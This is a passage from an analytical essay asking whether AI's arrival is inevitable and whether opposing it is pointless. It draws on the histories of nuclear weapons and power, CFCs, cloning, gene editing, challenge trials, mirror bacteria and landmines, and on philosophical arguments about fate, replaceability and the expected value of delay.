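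Followers can also learn from a leader's model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

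This dispute bears on whether a pause by the leaders would be pointless. The three-month lag is the followers' distance behind leaders who keep advancing, so it doesn't show how fast the followers would advance if the leaders stopped. If they depend heavily on the leaders' models, a pause in the United States would slow them too. If distillation is a minor factor, they would catch up in a few months and keep advancing.

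### What would count as success

Nine nuclear states in 81 years can reasonably count as containment, because the world has survived that many so far. The same number of superintelligence developers would not be containment if a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everybody. Nuclear weapons would have posed a similar problem if a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, as some scientists on the wartime bomb project briefly worried it might. The first test, in 1945, would then have been a global catastrophe, 23 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed.

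Suppose each developer of superintelligence had an independent 5% chance of losing control of it and causing a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe would be 5% with one developer, about 10% with two, and 37% with nine (1 − 0.95<sup>9</sup>). Non-proliferation would lower the risk by keeping the number of developers small, but even if it stopped everyone after the first, the 5% risk would remain.

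The right standard depends on what people fear.

| Fear | What would count as success | Nuclear record by the same standard |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to make weapons | A few states or firms hold the dangerous systems and guard them | Good so far: nine states and no terrorist bomb |
| One country uses AI to dominate the rest | Its rivals can match it or stop it | Mixed: the American monopoly lasted four years, and an arms race followed |
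| Someone loses control of a superintelligence | Nobody builds one until people know how to control it | Failure: the United States had the bomb within seven years of the discovery of fission |

Hendrycks and colleagues apply non-proliferation only to the first of these fears. For the others they rely on deterrence, since they think voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the rivalry between states. They expect that any country that sought dominance through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. But nuclear deterrence, to whatever extent it has worked, has stopped countries from using weapons they already had, whereas sabotage would have to stop them from building something. The nearest nuclear precedent is discouraging,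 since Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 did not end Iraq's efforts to build a bomb.

Superintelligence may be easier to refuse than the bomb in one respect. Robichaud argues that international control failed in 1946 partly because neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Each could expect his country to be safer with it. A superintelligence that nobody can control would also endanger the country that built it, and Borretti argues that if Americans can understand this, so can the Chinese government.

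Fear of losing control leads governments to hold back only if they think it is likely enough. Suppose a government values the status quo at 100, sole possession of a superintelligence it can control at 150, and losing control at zero. If its rival holds back, the government will prefer to do the same only if it puts the chance of losing control above one in three, because (1 − 1/3) × 150 = 100. A government that puts the chance at 10% will want to build. Two governments could be equally rational and equally afraid of catastrophe and still fail to agree, because one is more confident that its engineers can keep control.

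Nuclear weapons refute the claim that powerful technologies always spread, since a single exception is enough, but they don't show that people can contain AI. The countries that gave up the bomb were mostly not the leading rivals. They were giving up something that inspectors could detect and nobody could copy, and the world could tolerate nine others keeping it.

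## Other technologies that were refused, slowed or abandoned

Nuclear weapons are a single, unusual case, so we can't learn much from them about when people manage to hold a technology back. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has looked for other cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. It excludes cases such as a firm dropping a product because it would lose money, or an army rejecting a gas because the wind might blow it back over its own troops. The group wants to know when ethical objections, or risks to people who have no say, can outweigh a large incentive.

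AI Impacts has investigated geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then infect them on purpose. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the group's rough estimates of what people gave up. For geoengineering, the estimate is $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. For nuclear power, it is $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year, and for challenge trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, it is $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives.

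These figures measure what society lost, which can be far more than anyone could have earned. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air for people who don't own the reactors. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It also concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology when enforceable rules support them, and that scientists have the most influence while a field is young. It argues that regulators tend to refuse approval because the public blames them when something they approved goes wrong and gives them little credit when things go well.

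AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons, the genetic engineering of people and landmines as plausible cases that it has not investigated.

### Nuclear power

In 1970 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, imagined a speech given in 1995 that called the atom's energy "the lifeblood of our society" (Undark, 2024). In 1975, when the world had about 92 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity, Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), forecast 1,355 GW by 1990 and 3,600 GW by 2000. Actual capacity was 326 GW at the end of 1990 (IAEA, 1991) and about 350 GW in 2000.

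Slower growth in demand for electricity explains part of the gap. The forecast implied about 9,000 GW of total generating capacity by 2000, 40% of it nuclear, but the world had roughly 3,500 GW. Even so, 40% of that would have been 1,400 GW, four times the nuclear capacity the industry built.

Goodman and Krymm thought the economic case for nuclear power was clear. After the price of oil quadrupled in 1973–74, they estimated that the fuel for nuclear electricity would cost a quarter as much as oil, and that within three or four years the savings would repay the higher cost of building a reactor. They recognized that licensing, finance and public attitudes might hinder its spread, but they could not quantify several of these constraints.

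In the United States, constraints on nuclear power worked mostly by raising costs. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It attributes this to safety rules that kept getting stricter, sometimes during construction, but does not establish whether opponents intended this result. The slowdown then reinforced itself, because reactors had become cheaper as companies built more of them, and from about 1970 companies built too few to keep learning.

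France and Italy both have little oil of their own, but they made opposite choices about nuclear power. After the oil crisis, France adopted a plan to generate most of its electricity from nuclear power, without a public or parliamentary debate, and it now gets about 70% of its electricity that way. Italy held a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed its four plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected them in a second referendum in 2011.

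Germany changed its policy on nuclear power several times. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided on a slow phase-out around 2000, and Angela Merkel's government reversed it. Merkel reversed course again after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, when Germany was getting about a quarter of its electricity from reactors. Germany closed eight reactors that year and the last three in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

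AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half the reactors cost Germany about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The closures saved about $0.2 billion a year in nuclear waste and accident risk. Germany fits AI Impacts' own criterion poorly, since many Germans feared being directly harmed by an accident in Germany. But it did give up a working technology that it had already paid for.

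Many politicians now regret decisions to abandon nuclear power. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called Europe's turn away from it a "strategic mistake" (Bloomberg, *EU Made ‘Mistake’ in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says*, 2026). Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and in April 2026 the government signed a letter of intent to buy the country's reactors (Turki, *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants*, 2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz also regrets his country's exit but calls it "irreversible" (Brussels Signal, *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree*, 2026). In June 2026 a group of former plant managers wrote to him that the recently closed reactors could run again, citing a report that lists up to 14 candidates.

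So far the nuclear revival consists more of plans than of electricity. Lederer (2026), in *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*, reports that companies are building more than 60 reactors and that the IAEA expects demand from AI data centres to help drive growth. Hunt (2026), in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (SMRs are small modular reactors), reports that the agency's projections of capacity in 2060 range from 696 GW to 1,284 GW. But capacity at the end of 2025 was 377 GW, barely above its level in 2000, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell that year from 8.7% to 8.4%. Green (2026), in *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, points out that reactors outside China generated 14% less in 2025 than in 2006. Green campaigns against nuclear power, but the IAEA's upper figure also calls for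 caution, given the agency's forecasting record.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap gases that don't burn and aren't poisonous, and by the 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, which was fairly easy because other propellants and simple pumps could replace them.

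CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded. It had little reason to develop a more expensive gas that nobody would be forced to buy. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and governments began to negotiate seriously. DuPont resumed its research in 1986.

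Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Six months later DuPont announced that it would stop making them. In 1990 the members agreed on a complete phase-out and a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so they gained little by staying out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of the chemicals the treaty controls has fallen by about 99%.

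Historians disagree about how much DuPont's interests contributed to the ban on CFCs. The company could expect to sell patented substitutes at a higher price once a ban removed the cheaper competition, but it had the same opportunity in 1980 and didn't take it until governments looked likely to act.

The ban has needed enforcement. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose unexpectedly after 2012. Scientists used atmospheric measurements to trace emissions to eastern China, where factories were illegally using the gas to make foam. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities intervened. The illegal use was profitable, and scientists detected it only because monitoring stations had kept measuring CFC-11 after the ban.

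### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. The United States has no federal ban, although several states ban it. A group called Clonaid claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born but never produced evidence.

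Barnett and colleagues discount human cloning because its benefits would be slow to arrive, but they still accept that it appears to be a counterexample to their view. They may be conceding too much. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by the same method in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos and got two live infants. Anyone who tried this with people would have to expect many miscarriages and probably some very sick children. Few parents want a clone badly enough to accept those risks, and a state that wanted copies of its best scientists would have to wait more than 20 years for them to grow up.

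There is more demand for heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child's descendants inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because doctors can already prevent a father from passing on HIV, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 eighteen scientists from seven countries called for a global moratorium.

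The restraint is under more pressure now. In 2025 several American start-ups, including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said they would research editing embryos to prevent disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would not go further unless the research showed the method to be safe. In May 2025 two professional societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry association asked for a ten-year international moratorium. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it has to renew the bar every year.

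Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can avoid it without editing, because a clinic can make several embryos, test them and implant one that doesn't carry the disease. Editing would offer something new mainly to the few couples whose embryos would all be affected, or to parents who want to change many genes at once, which nobody yet knows how to do safely. If the method improves, the second group could become much larger, and the moratorium would then have to withstand more demand for editing than it has so far.

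### Human challenge trials

A challenge trial deliberately infects volunteers to test a vaccine. It needs far fewer people than an ordinary trial, which gives thousands a vaccine or a placebo and waits to see who catches the disease, and it can finish in about two months. Researchers have run at least 60 challenge trials since 1970, against diseases such as malaria and cholera, so the method has not been refused outright. But in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, Congress passed the law that created institutional review boards, committees that must approve research on people. The boards have reason to be cautious because they can expect public blame for a death but rarely share the credit for a discovery.

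During the COVID-19 pandemic, about 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in a trial that would deliberately infect participants with the virus. Researchers ran such a trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Some opponents had warned that deliberate infection would damage public confidence in vaccines. *Research ethics and public trust in vaccines* (Eyal, 2022) examines this objection.

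AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a companion to the study of the same title on nuclear power, estimates that challenge trials could have made COVID-19 vaccines available two months earlier. It uses estimates that the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million Americans over 25 months. If those losses were spread evenly, the two months would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives. A cruder comparison of deaths before and after the vaccines arrived gives only 20,000 lives saved.

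The estimated two-month saving is doubtful because it assumes that researchers could have finished preparing a challenge trial by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began. They would have had to grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that makes people only mildly ill, which the same study says usually takes 12–18 months and at least eight. Even in eight months, a team that started in January 2020, when the virus's genome became public, would have been ready in September and had results in November. Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial on 18 November. AI Impacts also considers a faster plan, exposing volunteers directly to sick people, but calls it very speculative. Preparing a standard challenge trial for each likely family of viruses before a pandemic might have saved more time.

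So the boards probably did less harm in 2020 than AI Impacts supposes, at least for COVID-19. Pfizer and Moderna had a real incentive, since each earned tens of billions of dollars from its vaccine, but they already had a fast route to approval.

### Mirror bacteria, radiological weapons and a Soviet network

Scientists are trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars, and a mirror bacterium would have both reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and natural predators might be unable to consume it, so it could infect people, animals and plants without much to stop it. They thought that building one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody attempt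 or fund the work. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

Refusing to create living mirror cells means giving up unusually little. Companies want mirror-image molecules for drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make those molecules without a living mirror cell, and the 38 scientists did not object to that. The refusal is also almost untested, and it will matter more if the remaining steps become easy enough for a small laboratory.

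Matthijs Maas's list in Verfassungsblog adds two government projects. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, sometimes called "death dust", which would have spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The material decays in storage and endangers the troops who handle it, and nuclear bombs were far more destructive. The other project is OGAS, a national computer network that the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed in the 1960s to help run the planned economy. Soviet leaders declined to fund it in full in 1970, after ministries had fought over who would control it. The network might not have worked, but its opponents were mostly protecting their own authority, which shows that people can stop a technology for reasons unrelated to its dangers.

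### Does restraint need a substitute?

Barnett and colleagues would explain most of these cases with their rule that people can hold back a technology only if it has a good, readily available substitute or its advantages arrive slowly.

| Technology | Substitute at the time | When the advantage would come | Does the rule fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Coal, gas, oil | At once, but modest | Yes |
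| CFCs | For spray cans, but not for most refrigeration | At once | Only partly |
| Human cloning | None that copies a person | After decades | Yes |
| Heritable gene editing | Embryo testing, for most couples | After years or decades | Yes |
| Challenge trials | Ordinary trials | Within months, if at all | Yes, if ordinary trials were fast enough |
| Radiological weapons | Nuclear bombs | At once | Yes |
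| OGAS | Existing methods of planning | After many years, if at all | Probably |
| Mirror bacteria | Mirror molecules made by chemists | After a decade or more | Yes, so far |

The rule fits these cases well. Even Germany's costly exit is consistent with it, because $3.4 billion a year is less than a tenth of 1% of the German economy, too little to bankrupt the country or lead to its conquest.

CFCs are the worst fit for the rule that opponents of a technology need a readily available substitute. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFCs even though many of their uses had no good substitute ready, and the substitutes appeared largely because of that agreement. Defenders of the rule can point out that chemists already knew of promising candidates, and can argue that companies would have balked if the search had looked hopeless. But then "readily available" has to include things that nobody sells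 yet, and opponents of a technology can sometimes bring about the substitutes that the rule requires.

The rule covers when people can refuse a technology, but not whether they will. France and Italy could both have bought coal and gas instead of using nuclear power, but only Italy gave it up. Politics can therefore decide the outcome for technologies that have substitutes, which may well be most of them.

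Saying what would refute the rule is harder, because a defender can call even a 30-year refusal a delay. People first have to agree how long a refusal must last to count against the rule. To answer Drago's charge that the position is unfalsifiable, they also have to judge the technology's advantage and its substitutes before they know the outcome.

Goodman and Krymm's article records their view in 1975 that, on cost alone, nearly all new power stations running around the clock from 1980 should be nuclear, except in countries with large unused reserves of coal or hydropower. Anyone who combined their figures with the rule that countries adopt a technology when it has no good substitute would have expected Italy to build many reactors. Italy refused, and relied on imported fuel and electricity, some of it from French reactors. The rule still fits this case because oil became cheap again in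 the 1980s and gas-fired power stations improved, but nobody in 1975 could count on either. So even an honest advance judgment that a technology has no good substitute can be wrong, and such judgments about AI could be wrong in the same way.

To clearly refute the rule, we would need a technology that everybody expected to bring quick and overwhelming advantages, that had no substitute, and that capable countries still went without for decades. None of the eight cases in the table qualifies. The closest is the nuclear bomb, which some two dozen countries could build and haven't, though its advantages are open to dispute and some of those countries are protected by an ally. The rule has therefore passed mostly easy tests, and very few hard ones exist.

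The rule also leaves out that, in most of these cases, a few people could say no and had little to gain by saying yes. Review boards approve challenge trials, regulators license reactors, a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and only a few laboratories could attempt a mirror cell. DuPont, the exception, had a lot to lose, but it gave way once it could make money from the alternative. AI also has only a few leading developers, but they expect to profit from continuing, and AI Impacts thinks they will capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture that of nuclear power.

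### When restraint ends

Restraint can also end after it has succeeded for years. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines had more than 160 members by 2025, and they had destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and by February 2026 they had become the first countries to withdraw. All five border Russia, which had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and their governments argued that they could not do without a weapon that their most likely enemy used freely.

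Finland and Poland gave up mines in 2012, when war with Russia seemed remote, and reversed that decision when it no longer did, as Dafoe's account of competition predicts. But most other members stayed in the mine-ban treaty, including many with no such neighbour. The treaty probably prevented a good many deaths and injuries in the meantime, because mines laid in 2005 would still have been killing farmers in 2015.

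Some abandoned technologies are much easier to return to than others. Mines are cheap and simple, so a government that changes its mind can have them again fairly soon. Germany has been dismantling its reactors. Its former plant managers say that the staff and expertise are still available, but they want the dismantling suspended. Even if Merz's successor wanted nuclear power, restarting it would take years, new laws and investors willing to risk another change of policy. Companies have redesigned their refrigerators around gases other than CFCs, so there is hardly any CFC technology to go back to. Restraint seems to last longest when people can no longer return to the old technology or no longer need it. When they have only promised not to use something they could easily make, somebody has to keep persuading them to keep the promise.

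## Whether eventual arrival makes opposition pointless

The last step in the argument from past technologies is to infer that if a technology will eventually arrive and spread, opposing it changes nothing. Ancient philosophers debated a very similar inference.

### The Idle Argument

Cicero describes the Idle Argument in *On Fate* (44 BC), which the Logic Museum has online in translation. According to this argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor won't save you. One of the two is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers gave the argument its name because anyone who followed it would never do anything. Cicero notes that it can also be made without fate, by starting from "it has always been true that you will recover".

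The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but thought the argument failed. Suppose it is certain that the athlete Milo will wrestle at Olympia. It doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, which makes the call and the recovery "co-fated". Chrysippus allowed that some facts are "simple", meaning that they don't depend on other events in this way. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does.

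An argument about technology has the same flaw if its forecast assumes that opponents will do little. A technology may be likely to arrive only because governments probably won't ban it. Someone who then cites that likelihood to show that a ban would be pointless makes the patient's mistake, because the arrival is co-fated with the absence of a ban. Senator Blumenthal came close to this mistake when he explained his doubt about a pause by comparing the AI industry to a gold rush without many law enforcers, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. He chaired the subcommittee holding the hearing, and Congress can provide the missing enforcement. He did want rules of some kind, and in 2023 he proposed a licensing scheme for advanced AI with Senator Josh Hawley.

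Other versions avoid the flaw. Someone might argue that a technology will come because fifty firms in twenty countries can each build it, and no law could reach them all. This argument gives a reason why opposition would fail, and treats the technology's arrival like the death of Socrates. The reason may be wrong, but people can check it by counting the firms and looking at the laws. Dafoe's account of competition and the argument from multiple discovery are both of this kind.

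Philosophers still disagree about whether Chrysippus successfully defended the Stoics against the Idle Argument. His critic Carneades reformulated the objection, arguing that if earlier causes produce everything, then nothing is in our power. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a later version of the Idle Argument as a real problem for the Stoic view. But these objections give no reason to discourage only a technology's opponents, because if universal fate makes opposing AI pointless, it makes building AI pointless too.

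Even if a technology is sure to arrive, opposing it may still delay it or reduce the harm it does. Similarly, a patient with an incurable disease still has reason to call a doctor, who may be able to relieve the pain or add a few years of life.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

The modern argument usually appeals to what rivals will do rather than to fate. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation "or to wait for others to initiate it in our absence". Arms dealers and their governments have long reasoned this way. In 2014 Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters, and the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States.

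The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought the argument was very hard to challenge for anyone who judges actions only by their consequences, as he was inclined to do. If a chemist turns down a job in a chemical weapons laboratory and an equally good chemist takes it the next day, the refusal has saved nobody. People now call this the replaceability argument. Glover accepted that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he thought people claim far too easily that their actions make no difference.

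Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on Glover's essay, explains the mistakes he saw in the argument that one person's act makes no difference. One is to confuse a small share of a large problem with no effect at all. A donation won't end a famine, but it may save somebody's life. Another is to count an effect as zero because nobody can notice it. Glover imagined 100 bandits robbing 100 hungry villagers, who each have a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one villager's plate, he has plainly taken a person's lunch. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager notices any one bandit's theft, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concluded that each bandit has still done a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch.

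The bean example shows what is wrong with some claims about technologies to which many people each contribute a little, as thousands of engineers do to a large AI system. It doesn't apply to the chemist, because a replacement would do all of the same harm. Glover called the rule behind the example the Principle of Divisibility. It divides harm among contributors when the harm depends on them, so it doesn't solve the original puzzle if another bandit would have replaced an absent one.

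But perfect replacement is rare. When one person turns down a job, the employer usually has to pay slightly more to attract another, and at the higher pay it hires slightly fewer people. Let *s* be the percentage by which the supply of workers rises when pay goes up by 1%, and *d* the percentage by which employers cut the number they want. One refusal then shrinks the workforce by *d*/(*s* + *d*) of a person. If both are 1, it shrinks by half a person. If *s* is still 1 but employers have so much money that *d* is only 0.1, it shrinks by about a tenth of a person, so an ordinary engineer who refuses to work for a rich AI company may be almost fully replaceable. But if very few people can do the job, *s* may also be only 0.1, and the workforce again shrinks by half a person.

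The political philosopher James Christensen calls the arms dealers' version the inconsequence argument. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, he points out that an extra seller may push prices down, so an oppressive government can buy more weapons. He also argues that arms sales do what he calls expressed harm, which adds to the harm of other sales instead of replacing it. For a technology, the equivalent of an extra seller is a company that joins the competition and makes the technology cheaper or better.

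Christensen also separates what turns out to be true from what the seller had reason to believe. Suppose the evidence before a sale strongly suggests that nobody else is offering the same weapons at the same price, and the seller goes ahead. If another offer later comes to light, the sale made no difference, but the seller still did wrong by ignoring the evidence. *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* repeats an allegation that Prince Charles defended an appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying "if the UK doesn’t sell [arms] someone else will". That claim needs evidence about who the other sellers are and what they would charge. People who make the same claim about AI should be able to name the rival and say how far behind it is.

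Many people don't judge opposition by its consequences alone. In an example by the philosopher Victor Tadros, a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a traveller named Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, yet it seems plainly wrong for Jim to accept. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum criticized a university official who had asked what good a moral stand would have done, and replied that the good of a moral act is in the act itself. That is a reason for an engineer to resign, but it doesn't show that resigning will affect the technology.

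The replaceability argument also leaves out who would build the technology, when and how. A replacement may arrive later, come from a different country, charge different prices or take fewer precautions. Executives at AI companies rely on these differences when they say that a careful developer should build it first. They may be right, but then they can't also say that opposition changes nothing, because opposition could change who builds it first. That change could be for the worse, for example if protests slow a cautious company that has to listen to them but have no effect on a reckless one.

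### What a delay is worth

Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of delaying a technology by four years and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected delay is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, although the actual delay will be either four years or zero. The campaign has a 95% chance of failing and looking pointless afterwards, but failure wouldn't show that it was a bad bet beforehand.

Whether the campaign was worth attempting depends on how much work it took. If 1,000 people each gave a year of work to it, each person's share of the expected delay is about an hour and three-quarters. That may be trivial, but the delay affects the whole world. Glover's warning about the size of a share applies here. The 5% chance of success is also invented, and campaigners may overestimate their chances. The historical evidence on protest is the best check on that.

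A delay may also do harm. Barnett and colleagues think that full automation would bring medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives and perhaps end chronic pain. If they are right, some people would die during a delay whom those cures could have saved. About 62 million people die each year, so if the technology ended all death on the day it arrived, an expected delay of 0.2 years would lead to about 12 million more deaths.

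That is a real objection to delay, but it should be weighed against the risk of extinction. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill all of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, lowering the chance of that by 0.75 percentage points would save about 62 million lives on average, roughly the number of people who die each year. So even if AI would end death at once, a year's delay is worth having, for people now alive, if it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Someone who also counts future generations will favour delay more strongly, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a year's wait would make little difference to them.

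People can reasonably disagree about whether a year's delay would lower the risk that much. Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that another year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, should want the delay because it would lower the risk by one percentage point. For someone who starts from a risk of 1%, the same research would lower it by a tenth of a point, and they should want the delay only on the modest view of AI's benefits. The delay also helps only if people use the extra year to make the technology safer.

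A campaign can also backfire. Suppose the expected delay of 0.2 years lowers the risk by 0.2 points, but there is a 2% chance that the campaign puts a careless developer in the lead and raises the risk by 10 points. The expected increase is also 0.2 points (2% of 10), which cancels the reduction. Opponents therefore have to consider which companies they would slow, as well as by how much.

None of these calculations makes opposition pointless. If delay would cause millions of deaths, opposition is harmful, which is a different criticism. Barnett and colleagues partly recognise this, since they argue separately that automation is desirable and that people should speed it up. They end their essay with a job advertisement that reads, "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" But if engineers can bring automation forward by joining the company, other people can presumably delay it. Someone can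 consistently call a technology inevitable and still care when it arrives, but then its timing is worth arguing about.

### When people act on the belief

Beliefs about the future can change it. Robert Merton, the sociologist who counted multiple discoveries, gave the example of a sound bank in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. Customers hear a false rumour that the bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The bank can't pay them all, so it fails, which makes the rumour look correct. President Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear states may have had the opposite effect, since it encouraged governments to prevent what it predicted.

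Technology races can be self-fulfilling, like the run on Merton's bank. Two laboratories might each prefer not to build a dangerous system, but build it anyway if they think the other is more likely than not to do so. If both put the chance at 60%, both build, and each concludes that it was right about the other, whereas if both put it at 40%, neither builds. The two cases differ only in what the laboratories believe about each other.

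Moore's law shows that a shared forecast can also help a technology advance. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Each new generation of chips needed new machines, chemicals and design software from many companies, and a company that was ready long before the others would have wasted its money. The forecast let them all plan for the same date, and from the 1990s until 2016 the industry published shared roadmaps that set out what had to be ready and when.

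Expectation alone wasn't enough, however. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but the chips got too hot, and speeds levelled off at around four gigahertz. So a shared belief can help people reach something that physics allows and that they are willing to pay for.

Fear of a rival can have the same effect even when the rival isn't racing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941, and at its peak it took about 0.4% of American national income a year. But in June 1942 German leaders decided against a large programme because they expected a bomb to take too long to affect the war. The Americans didn't know this. They tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after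 Germany surrendered.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and such a bomb would have been a disaster. Continuing the project after the evidence changed is harder to defend. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, and he left. No other scientist resigned for that reason. By then the project had momentum, and the war with Japan had become a new reason to finish.

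Somebody would very likely have built the atomic bomb eventually, as a determinist can argue, but the date plainly mattered. British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Without the fear of Hitler, though, the United States might not have spent so much so quickly, and the bomb could have come years later. A delay of even one year would probably have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although the war with Japan might have gone on longer and killed more people in other ways. A delay past Stalin's death in 1953 might have given international control a better chance, though nobody can know that.

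Other governments have raced against imaginary rivals. During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the United States hurried to match Soviet missiles, most of which didn't exist. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, assumed that the United States would cheat, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had ended the American one in 1969. These cases are famous because the fears were wrong, so they don't show how often such fears are wrong. American analysts also made the opposite mistake when they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. Still, the cases show that it is very useful to find out whether a rival is really racing.

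*On Inevitability* argues that a similar belief now shapes decisions about AI. Executives conclude they must build superintelligence first, and security officials conclude they must beat China. Many safety researchers look for ways to make superintelligence go well without asking whether people could prevent it. Borretti offers little evidence for this beyond his reading of what these groups say, and some safety researchers campaign for a ban. But his account of the safety researchers is plausible, because someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive has no reason to work on stopping it.

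### Inevitability as persuasion

People who benefit from a technology also have a reason to call it inevitable. In 2012 the writer L. M. Sacasas coined the term "Borg Complex" for the habit of asserting or assuming that resistance to technology is futile, after the aliens in *Star Trek* who tell their victims the same thing. *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, an issue of his newsletter The Convivial Society, lists the symptoms, which include using "Luddite" as a casual insult and bringing up history only to dismiss present concerns. People often use the argument from past technologies in this second way.

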